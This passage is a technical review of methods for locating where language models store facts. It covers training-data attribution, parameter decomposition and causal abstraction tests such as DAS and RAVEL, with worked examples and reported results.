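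At the start of its training, the small matrix for capitals gives Rome and Paris equal probability. The query about France has the key (1, 0) and $\delta$ = (0.5, −0.5). A document stating the same fact has the same key and $\delta$, so it scores 0.5. A document that places the Louvre in Paris has the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.3, although it never mentions the capital of France. A document that gives Rome as Italy's capital also has the key (0.6, 0.8), but it scores −0.3. A passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a passage with two sentences like the one about the Louvre would score higher than a single statement of the fact.

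The scores also shrink as the model learns. When it gives Paris a probability of 99 per cent, $\delta$ falls to (0.01, −0.01) and the document stating the fact scores only 0.0002. Attribution researchers call this saturation. A document can score close to zero at the end of training because the model has already learned the fact it states.

### Tests against text search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built an early benchmark for this task. They fine-tuned mT5-base on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and chose facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They then tested how well attribution methods could pick out the sentences stating each fact from a set that included about 300 distractors. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct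 sentence always ranks first and 50 if the first correct sentence always ranks second.

BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, scored 77.6 without using the model. TracIn, which adds up gradient products from several checkpoints and leaves out the Hessian, scored 48.6, or 62.4 with checkpoints from before fine-tuning. Saturation may explain the improvement, since the gradients are larger before the model learns a fact. But at those checkpoints the model had not yet learned from the fact's source, so TracIn may also be detecting little more than similar text.

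The order reversed on invented facts with varied wording, where TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. Gradient methods such as TracIn can therefore find the source of a fact when the fact is new to the model and word overlap is a weaker clue.

The best layer for retrieving training documents need not be the one that stores the facts. Akyürek and colleagues found that TracIn worked best on real facts when they used only the gradients of the embedding layer. A simpler explanation than storage in that layer is that its gradients are good at matching documents that share words with the query. Matching answers can mislead in a similar way. *FASTTRACK* (2024), which presents a rival fact-tracing method, reports that TracIn tends to retrieve sentences with the same missing word, probably because they produce similar gradients.

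Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the test to a full pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, approximates the Hessian from the gradients and scales each passage's corrected gradient to the same magnitude, so that long passages don't rank higher just because of their size. They searched the whole corpus for passages that influenced the model's answers to 5,415 factual prompts.

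To judge the results, the researchers used a language model to check whether the retrieved passages supported the fact (its error rates were 11 to 13 per cent). They also trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the right answer's probability. The last column of the table averages this change over the top ten passages for each fact. Gecko is a model that retrieves passages with similar meaning.

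| Method | Mean reciprocal rank (maximum 1) | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model's answer. Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that change the answer. A smaller test showed the same pattern on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where annotations identify the sentences that state each fact. A training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a sentence that TrackStar retrieved.

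Some of the influential passages supplied partial clues. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. Other passages repeated the answer in an unrelated context. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages repeatedly stated that a web page was available in English. A few were noise, such as a podcast listing identified as influential for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

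If the model answered "Addis Ababa" based on the man's first name, it may store no link between him and his place of death, and there would be no storage site to find. Attribution could therefore help researchers choose which facts to try to locate. For facts mentioned 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40 per cent matched at least part of one entity's name.

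The test with one more training step can also miss a document that taught the model a fact early on, because it measures only what the finished model would learn from training on that document again. Chang and colleagues suggest that this saturation partly explains why their method found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. They also found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew larger and trained for longer, so the passages that state a fact and those that influence the answer may overlap more in today's models. A method that works on a small set of candidates may still fail on a large one. An earlier gradient method, TRAK, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each fact had 300 distractors and 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million sentences.

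### Where influence falls in a large model

Chang and colleagues scored documents for the model as a whole. Grosse and colleagues also split the scores among nine groups of layers in their 52-billion-parameter model. Averaged over many queries, influence was spread about evenly across the layers. It was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple factual completions, such as "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

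This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Meng and colleagues that middle MLP layers store facts. Grosse and colleagues consider a different result consistent with that claim. They ranked documents by their influence on one third of the layers at a time, and documents related to the query by theme tended to rank higher for the middle third. For the inflation query, the top document for the middle third discussed trade deficits and consumer confidence but didn't name the Consumer Price Index, while the top documents for the lower and upper thirds both named it. If documents that contain a fact should rank highly for the layers that store it, this example is evidence against storage in the middle layers.

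It doesn't follow that facts are in the upper layers instead. Close to the output, the gradient $\delta$ depends heavily on which word comes next, so any document containing the answer is likely to score highly there, whatever it says about the subject. Grosse and colleagues also calculated influence only for MLP weights, partly because Meng and colleagues had already located facts in MLP layers. The calculation left out attention and the embeddings, so its results can't independently support that location. In the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues, where the embeddings held the facts, the same calculation would have assigned all of the influence to the MLP.

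Ranking documents separately for each site may still be the most useful part of this work for storage claims, because it could reveal a router. If the top documents for a site are about the capitals of Peru, Kenya and Japan as well as France, the site probably handles capitals in general. The site is a better candidate for the store if its top documents are about France and Paris and those for control sites are not.

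Researchers would have to account for word order. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question. "Paris is the capital of France" should therefore do little for a model completing "The capital of France is". This makes sense if training stores key–value pairs, since the model learns to predict "France" from "Paris" in that sentence. Researchers should state which direction a list of source documents covers, as they should for the storage claim itself.

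### Connecting training data to components

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) connected training data to parts of a model by experiment, without influence scores. They trained four-layer transformers on 100 invented pairs of tokens embedded in background text from ten templates. They controlled the diversity of the data by changing how many templates each pair appeared in. In some versions of the task, models trained on low-diversity data learned the pairs but failed to recall them in unfamiliar templates.

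To find which weights were responsible, Behnia and colleagues transplanted modules from a model trained on diverse data and then trained the other modules on the less diverse data. For factual recall, improving only the embedding layer or only the output layer did not solve the problem, but improving both helped. The benefit of improving each layer depended on the other, which an influence calculation that treated the two as independent would have missed.

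This is good evidence that a property of the training data affects particular modules. It doesn't locate any of the 100 pairs, because all the pairs had the same diversity and the modules were whole layers. No published study seems to have tested an individual fact by predicting its site from the influence of the training documents, retraining the model without those documents and checking the site. Chang and colleagues consider such retraining intractable for the full pretraining of a large model.

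### Retraining without the documents

Researchers can check an influence score with less compute than full retraining by taking a single training step on a document that states the fact. They let only the weights at the claimed site change, then repeat the step at control sites of the same size. If the answer's probability rises much more when the claimed site is updated, the influence score's split by layer doesn't depend entirely on an approximate Hessian. But like a successful edit, this result shows where the model can learn the fact, which may not be where it already stores it.

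Retraining could show where the model did learn it, and need not start from the beginning. A researcher could choose a fact that the model learned between two late checkpoints, return to the earlier one and resume training twice. Both runs would use the same text in the same order, except that one would replace the documents that teach the fact. A storage claim would then have to meet three conditions:

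- At the earlier checkpoint, where the model still has something to learn, the documents exert much more of their influence through the site than through control sites. The concentration must also be greater than for other facts of the same kind, since some layers may attract influence from any simple fact.
- The model trained without the documents doesn't know the fact.
- Copying the weights at the site from the model that saw the documents into the one that didn't makes the fact appear, and the reverse copy removes it. Copying control sites does neither.

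Removing all the relevant documents may be difficult. Grosse and colleagues found no case in which a single training text dominated the influence on an answer. Liu and colleagues' cut-off of 108 documents for English also suggests that a recalled fact usually has many sources. Text in other languages can teach the fact too. OLMo correctly recalled 384 facts in Catalan that fell below the best cut-off for that language, and Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English. Other documents may imply the fact without stating it. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a passage saying that a man was born in Amsterdam helps the model guess that he spoke Dutch. If the model still recalls the fact after the removal, the experiment has missed some of the fact's sources and can't test the site.

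The replacement documents matter just as much. If the removed documents were the main source of information about the subject, the second model may never form a component that responds to the subject's name. Copying that component from the first model could then restore the answer in combination with other weights, even though the component only helps retrieve the fact and doesn't store it. The replacements should mention the subject and the object about as often as the originals did, but never link them. Both models would then have learned about the subject and be equally likely to produce the object as a general guess, and would differ mainly in whether they had been trained on the fact.

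A model trained without the documents that contain a fact will differ from one trained on the full set in ways unrelated to the fact, so the researcher needs a third run that omits an equal number of unrelated documents. The difference between that run and the full one shows how much a site in the model changes by chance. One pair of runs can test hundreds of facts if each run omits the documents for a different half of them. Each fact is then present in only one of the two models, and the facts that a site is not supposed to store serve as controls for the fact it is supposed to store.

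## Decomposing the weights into key–value pairs

Retraining could show that the weights at a site came to hold a fact, but if the site is a whole matrix, those weights also serve thousands of other facts. To claim that one piece of the matrix stores France's capital, a researcher needs a way to divide the matrix. Neurons are the obvious choice because the architecture defines them and each has its own output weights. However, a model can store far more facts if they share neurons, and a shared neuron can't be the site of just one fact.

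### One pair, every neuron

*MLPs are Hebbians*, from July 2026, gives a recipe for writing facts into an MLP layer directly, without training. The layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\phi(x)$ lists the activity of the layer's $m$ neurons. The entries of $A$ and $G$ are random numbers. The facts enter only through the output matrix,

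$$B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^T$$

where $k_i$ represents the subject of fact $i$ and $v_i$ its answer. Each fact adds exactly one key–value pair. But because $A$ and $G$ are random, practically every entry of $\phi(k_i)$ differs from zero, so that one pair changes the output weights of every neuron.

Two neurons are enough to show how this misleads a neuron-by-neuron search. Let their activity be (1, 1) for France and (1, −1) for Italy, with the usual values of (0, 1) for Paris and (1, 0) for Rome. Halving each pair so that the outputs have length one gives

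$$B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The model answers both questions correctly, each with a lead of 1. Silencing the first neuron leaves both leads at 1, and silencing the second reduces both to 0. An experimenter would conclude that the second neuron stores both facts and the first stores neither. But subtracting the France pair removes Paris and leaves Rome unchanged.

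Sharing neurons also lets a layer store more facts. With one neuron per fact, a layer can store only $m$ facts. In the construction, interference from other facts grows like $\sqrt{F \log F/(md)}$, where $F$ is the number of facts and $d$ is the length of the subject and answer vectors, so $F$ can grow nearly in proportion to $m \times d$ without increasing the interference. Language models appear to store facts at close to the best possible rate per weight, and the paper argues that accounts with one neuron per fact can't explain this. The construction shows that a fact can have a precise location in the weights that no list of neurons would reveal, but it doesn't show that training produces the same arrangement.

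### An attempt to read the neurons

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out neuron by neuron how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and reduced the model's recall to five of its MLP layers. The input to these layers was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and the output indicated the sport. This reduced model was right for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

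The simplest hypothesis was that some neurons detect a full name. A neuron could respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but to neither alone, and then write all the model's stored information about Michael Jordan. In that case, the same neurons should matter for every fact about him. The team found nine such facts, silenced each neuron in turn at the "Jordan" token, and compared the effects. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between his draft year and the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years. By contrast, the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B affected many facts about one person. In Pythia, however, other neurons could have compensated for the silenced one and blurred its effects.

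The name-detecting neurons were hard to find for another reason. For each neuron that directly influenced the answer, the team measured

$$\text{excess} = E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither})$$

where $E$ is the average activity. A neuron that responds only to the full name has a positive excess, and one that adds up separate responses to the two names has none. Only about 23 per cent of the typical neuron's excess arose in its own non-linear step. The rest came from earlier layers, which had already begun combining the names. Cutting the connections between the five layers also damaged recall, as one would expect if the lookup takes several steps.

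The team also hypothesized that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. A lookup needs this kind of scrambling because a neuron that added its responses to the first and last names could not respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan. The early layers did break up the additive structure of names, but they also contained information about the sport and responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, so they weren't only scrambling. The team thought a mixture of scrambling and lookup was plausible but extremely hard to refute.

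The researchers found one neuron with a fairly clear role. Its activity ranked a random baseball player above a random other athlete 89 per cent of the time, and replacing that activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron responded to many athletes, and on Wikipedia it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". The researchers located a computation in five layers and worked out part of one neuron's role, but they did not identify the weights that link any one athlete to a sport. They think they mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal.

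### The same matrix divides in many ways

If neurons are the wrong unit, key–value pairs are the natural alternative, but a matrix doesn't come with a list of its pairs. The two-neuron matrix is the sum of a France pair and an Italy pair. It is equally the sum of its two neurons:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

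There are infinitely many other ways to divide $B$. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can write $B = (BM)M^{-1}$, and each column of $BM$ times the matching row of $M^{-1}$ is a rank-one part. All these divisions give the same output for every input, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which is right.

A theorem in *MLPs are Hebbians* makes the problem vivid. Take any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_F$, write $a_i$ for the neuron activity that each produces, and let $S$ be the average of $a_i a_i^T$. If $S$ is invertible, then

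$$B = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i (B a_i)(S^{-1}a_i)^T$$

because the sum of the $a_i a_i^T$ cancels against $S^{-1}$. The paper uses this to show that a trained MLP layer has the same form as its construction. But the algebra works whatever the inputs are. One could write the same matrix as a sum over 10,000 facts or over 10,000 strings of random letters, provided that their activity covers every direction. Writing a matrix as a sum of facts therefore gives no evidence that it stores them.

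### Four requirements

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that narrow the choice by asking how the model uses the parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^T + \Delta$$

Each $V_c$ is a key and each $U_c$ a value, and $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave out. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which is essential if it stores more facts than it has dimensions. The decomposition has to meet four requirements:

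- The parts sum to the original weights. Including $\Delta$ makes this exact, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.
- The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- An experimenter can remove the parts that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each part is simple. Rank one guarantees some simplicity, and a further penalty discourages parts that the model needs often.

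The training procedure starts with random parts and improves them over many batches of text:

1. Run the original model and record its predictions.
2. Have a second network estimate, for every part at every token, an importance $g$ between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed).
3. Multiply each part by $g + (1-g)r$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. A needed part stays at full strength, and an unneeded part can take any strength from zero to full.
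4. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its predictions with the original ones.
5. Adjust the parts and the second network to reduce the difference, while penalising high importance and frequent use.

For the two-neuron matrix, splitting the weights into facts does no better on the first three requirements than splitting them into neurons. Each France question can be answered with only the France pair, but also with only the second neuron, because the first neuron adds the same amount to Paris and Rome and so never affects the answer.

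The penalty on frequent use breaks the tie. A part that is fully needed $n$ times in a batch adds roughly $n \log_2(1+n)$ to the penalty. With three questions about each country, the second neuron is needed six times, giving a penalty of $6\log_2 7 = 16.8$. The two fact pairs are needed three times each, giving a total penalty of $2 \times 3\log_2 4 = 12$. The decomposition therefore depends on the text as well as the weights, and a different mix of questions could favour different parts.

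The same penalty matters whenever facts share an answer or a subject. If $v$ stands for basketball and two players have the keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, then

$$v k_1^T + v k_2^T = v(k_1 + k_2)^T$$

Two facts have merged into one rank-one part, and its rank does not show this. France's capital and language can merge the same way if they share a key, which is likely in "France's capital is", where the model processes "France" before the relation. The penalty rewards splitting such a part when its facts are needed for different questions. It may not always separate them, since Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts were involved in two unrelated computations.

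### How the removal test became stricter

Braun and colleagues introduced the earliest of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in 2025. On each input, APD kept only a fixed number of parts and removed all the others together. This test is too easy to pass. Suppose a pure router passes its input on unchanged, so that its matrix is the identity, and three subjects have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We could split the matrix into three parts, each of which reads one subject's key and writes that same vector, plus a remainder that makes the total equal the identity. If we keep only the matching part for each subject, every output is correct, and the router appears to store three separate facts.

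But if the part for (0.6, 0.8) stays on when the input is (1, 0), the output becomes (1.36, 0.48). Bushnaq and colleagues give a general version of this argument, in which the invented parts amount to a lookup table of the training text. The third requirement matters so much for storage claims because it rules out such tables by requiring the right output under every combination of removals.

APD also had three practical problems. Each part was as large as the whole model, the researcher had to choose in advance how many parts an input would need, and the method judged importance by gradients, which often predict the effect of removing a part poorly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three. Its rank-one parts took far less memory, a second network learned how many parts each input needed, and the method tested importance by removing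 random amounts of the unneeded parts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that APD could not handle in practice.

Random removal can still miss the worst combinations. Suppose 100 unneeded parts each shift the score for Rome by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Scaling them at random typically shifts the total by about 0.3, but removing only the parts that push it downwards shifts it by 5, which could easily change the answer. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination. It also introduced the penalty on frequent use.

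The adversary can be too strict. A layer that stores many facts with overlapping keys has this kind of interference, so an unlimited adversary could reject a correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversary by making it use the same removals for every text in a batch, so it can't tune them to the noise in one text. They don't know how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

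### What a decomposed language model contained

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which the model used about 10,000. On average, 205 parts mattered at each token. They did not decompose the embeddings, so the method would have missed any facts stored there.

The original model's average loss on new text was 2.71. With all the parts at full strength and $\Delta$ removed, it was 2.72. Randomly removing unneeded parts raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the parts with non-zero importance raised it to 2.94. That last increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12 per cent of its training. A decomposition with these errors could describe common patterns well and still lose many rare facts.

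The results were worse in the adversarial test, in which Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging ways to remove supposedly unneeded parts. They measured the gap between the altered and original predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The gap was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, by which point the removals had wrecked the predictions. The importance estimates are therefore only roughly right, and a claim that some part is irrelevant to a fact needs to be checked separately.

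One of their case studies shows how a small set of parts can appear to explain an answer. For "The princess lost her crown", six parts were enough to make the model predict "her" when the others were switched off. When an adversary could switch the others back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05 per cent, because the six parts could not outweigh the rest of the model, which favoured other words. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts. Sufficiency tests that remove nearly everything else generally have this weakness, because they also remove the parts that favour other answers.

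Different training runs also produced different parts. The researchers matched each part in one run with the most similar part in another and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Keys scored 0.52 on average and values 0.48. Complete pairs scored 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts, so the similarity was far above chance, but a typical pair had no close match. Transcoders, which imitate each MLP layer with a wider and sparser network, scored 0.81 with their usual training. They scored only 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, which is closer to how VPD works.

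Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is one correct decomposition. They may be right, but a claim that a particular rank-one piece stores a fact is much weaker if a second run divides the same weights differently. The number of parts in use was much steadier, staying at about 6,500 to 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold, whereas a lookup table would have kept growing.

To test this in practice, they edited one part by hand. Its key responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced its value with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. A conventional low-rank update trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit. One trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did,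 but other text more. The researchers say they chose a favourable example.

The edit is decent evidence that the decomposition had found a useful key, since nobody had to train one. Like other edits, it is much weaker evidence of what the part stored before the edit. At least five other parts in the same matrix also responded to the start of emoticons.

The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues describe have grammatical or topical roles, such as responding to forms of "to be", newlines, conjunctions or brackets. None links one subject to one object. This may be partly because the researchers counted a part as used only if its average importance was above one in a million. A part that served a single fact needed less than once per million tokens would fall below that threshold.

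### Two athletes in GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) comes closest to isolating an individual fact. It applies SPD to GPT-2 small, using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 parts were active. In the layer 0 MLP, two parts were active only for Bryant, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for Woods.

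To test these parts, Christensen and Smith went back to the original weights and removed whatever lay along each part's directions:

$$W' = W - (\hat{u}^T W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^T$$

where $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the key and value scaled to length one. The probability of the right sport fell sharply for the athlete in question and changed little for the other athlete or for a set of 100 general facts. For Bryant, removing directions at both names did the most damage. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the removal had not wiped out every link between Woods and golf. Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network "stored" each fact.

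This is better evidence than a successful edit, because the removal adds no new answer and acts on the original weights. But with only two sentences, a part can count as unique to Woods just because it doesn't respond to Bryant. A part that only identifies Woods, as an entity cell might, would pass all of these tests. Christensen and Smith report no test of other facts about Woods, and their general facts concern other subjects, such as Serena Williams and the Eiffel Tower. The layer is also a reason for caution, because Nanda and colleagues treated the layer-0 MLP in Pythia as an extension of the token embedding. If GPT-2 small is similar, removing a part there may have much the same effect as blurring the name.

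Decomposing over so little text creates a more basic problem, which Christensen and Smith describe as cheating. Most of the weights play no part in processing two sentences, so the training procedure can use them to build a new, simpler mechanism that gives the same answers. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of layers with their decomposed versions at a time, so any new mechanism had to work alongside the original weights. Testing the directions in the original model is another safeguard. Neither makes up for the missing text, because requiring that few parts be needed on each input barely constrains the decomposition when there are only two inputs.

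They also argue that the facts can't be in the later MLP layers, since deleting the layer where editing works best didn't remove Bryant's sport. This is less conclusive than they claim, because another layer may have compensated for the deletion (the Hydra effect).

### What a decomposed pair has to pass

No decomposition has yet isolated an individual fact convincingly, but the requirements for doing so are fairly clear. The text used for the decomposition has to include cases that distinguish the fact from related ones. For (France, capital, Paris), it needs to cover France's language and currency, the capitals of other countries, and other questions whose answer is Paris. Without the last group, a part that promotes Paris after any French clue could be mistaken for the fact.

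The researcher should choose the pair using some phrasings and test it on others, because the search is large. If one part in a thousand happened to damage a given answer for unrelated reasons, a search through 10,000 parts would turn up about ten of them. The pair should then pass these tests:

- Subtracting $U_cV_c^T$ from the original weights removes the answer and spares the neighbouring facts, while subtracting control parts of the same size and layer doesn't.
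- The answer survives when an adversary removes the parts that the decomposition marks as unneeded, within limits the researcher sets beforehand.
- Other training runs produce a pair with nearly the same key and value, and subtracting it has the same effect. The low average similarity in Bushnaq and colleagues' model doesn't rule this out for one pair.

A pair that only marks the input as being about France could still pass if the questions were too narrow. Researchers can check for this by keeping the value but replacing the key with one for Peru. If the value carries the capital, the model should tend to give Paris as Peru's capital but still give Peru's language and currency correctly. If the value carries a label for France, the model should also tend to give France's language and currency for Peru. If neither happens, the result is harder to interpret, since later layers may need other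 signals about France before they can use the value.

Training gives another check. A single step changes the matrix in proportion to $-\delta a^T$, so the amount by which a text strengthens the pair is proportional to

$$-(U_c \cdot \delta)(V_c \cdot a)$$

Texts that state France's capital should strengthen the pair much more than texts that mention France and Paris without linking them. Bushnaq and colleagues propose using gradients in a similar way to see what each training step teaches a model. They also suggest decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. That could be a better place to start when testing claims about where a fact is stored, if the fine-tuning taught the model invented facts.

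## Testing the site against a causal model

Subtracting a key–value pair can show that an answer depends on it. In a stricter test, researchers write down a hypothesis about what a site holds, predict the language model's answer after a particular change there, and count how often the prediction is correct. The hypothesis is a causal model, which is a small set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. If matching changes to the causal model and the network lead to the same answers, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a public benchmark for methods that look for such variables inside language models.

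### Swapping one variable between two countries

The simplest causal model of factual recall has a subject, a relation and an object. If the subject is France and the relation is "capital", a table of facts gives the object, Paris. Changing the subject to Italy and keeping the relation gives Rome.

To test whether a site in the network carries the subject, an experimenter makes the same change there:

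1. Run the network on a source prompt about Italy, such as "Italy is a large country", and record the activity at the site.
2. Run it on the base prompt "The capital of France is", with the recorded activity in place of the site's own.
3. Check whether the answer is Rome, as the causal model predicts.

This is an interchange intervention, which amounts to activation patching with a specific prediction. The source prompt should not ask for a capital, because then a site that only carried the answer, "Rome", would also pass the test.

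The answer "Rome" still fits two hypotheses. The site may carry the country, in which case France's language should also change to Italian, or it may carry only the capital. A second causal model represents the capital-only hypothesis. It has separate variables for each country's capital and language, and the relation selects one of them. Swapping the capital variable should change France's capital to Rome but leave its language as French. The table compares the two models' predictions with invented answers from a network.

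| Base question | Source country | Prediction if the site carries the capital | Prediction if it carries the country | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital | Italy | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Italy's capital | France | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| France's capital | Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Japan's capital | Italy | Rome | Rome | Tokyo |
| France's language | Italy | French | Italian | French |
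| Italy's language | France | Italian | French | Italian |
| France's language | Japan | French | Japanese | Japanese |
| Japan's language | Italy | Japanese | Italian | Japanese |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps where the two answers match}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

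The capital hypothesis matches in six of eight cases (75 per cent) and the country hypothesis in four (50 per cent). On the capital questions alone, both would score 75 per cent, so an experiment using only those questions couldn't distinguish them.

A score of 50 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a site with no influence on the answer would get the same score. Such a site would leave the answers to all four language questions unchanged, as the capital hypothesis predicts. The results are therefore clearer with separate scores for the answers that should change and those that should stay the same.

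### Searching for the direction to swap

A variable may not line up with particular neurons. Suppose two neurons have the activity (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Italy. Later layers compute the capital from the sum of the two neurons, where a positive number means Paris and a negative one means Rome. They compute the language from the first neuron minus the second, where positive means French and negative means Italian. Swapping the first neuron's value between the two countries changes both answers, and swapping the second's changes neither.

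Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) does better. It changes France's activity to (0, −1). The sum is now −1, which means Rome, while the difference is still 1, which means French.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such directions by training. Let $h$ be the activity at the site, and let the columns of $Q$ be a few directions of length one at right angles to each other. The swap replaces only the part of the activity that lies along those directions:

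$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + QQ^T(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them until the swap makes the network give the causal model's answers as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter chooses the site and the number of directions.

### Changing one attribute of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for testing whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The city part has 3,552 cities, 150 prompt templates and six attributes, including country, continent and language. A typical test runs the network on "Paris is in the continent of" but replaces part of its activity with activity from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change to Asia, while the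 same swap on "People in Paris speak" should still give French.

The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as predicted, and the *Iso* score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two. Ordinary DAS trains only for *Cause*, so Huang and colleagues added multi-task DAS, which trains for both.

They searched Llama2-7B's residual stream at the last token of each name and kept the best layer. The table gives overall scores in per cent for names not used in the search and for prompt templates not used in it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

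| What the experimenters swapped | New names | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected single dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The ranking of the methods is informative, but their scores are not high. A feature that did nothing would have a Cause score near zero and an Iso score equal to the model's normal accuracy, so its average score could reach almost 50 per cent.

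Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. A swap that changed a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude moved together, but language and continent could be separated. All five methods that learned from labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. Perhaps the model infers a city's language partly from its country. If so, the hypothesis that the attributes are independent is wrong, and a low score is weak evidence about the site.

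The results by layer bear more directly on storage. Directions from early layers did not carry over to new cities. From layer 8, the swap often changed the country the model gave for new cities, and by layer 16 the Iso score had risen from 0.5 to 0.8. One explanation is that the early stream mostly identifies the city and does not yet contain its attributes, so no direction trained on other cities could pick out a new city's country. Swaps would then begin to work on new cities roughly where the model has looked up the attribute. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, though, and an attribute could also be present earlier in a form that DAS can't isolate.

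Mueller and colleagues included the city task in their benchmark, with country, continent and language as the variables. They dropped questions that the model got wrong without a swap, and made half the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute, so a swap with no effect scores about 50 per cent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported higher scores from one team's two extensions of DAS. The table gives interchange accuracy at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

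| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected single dimensions | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
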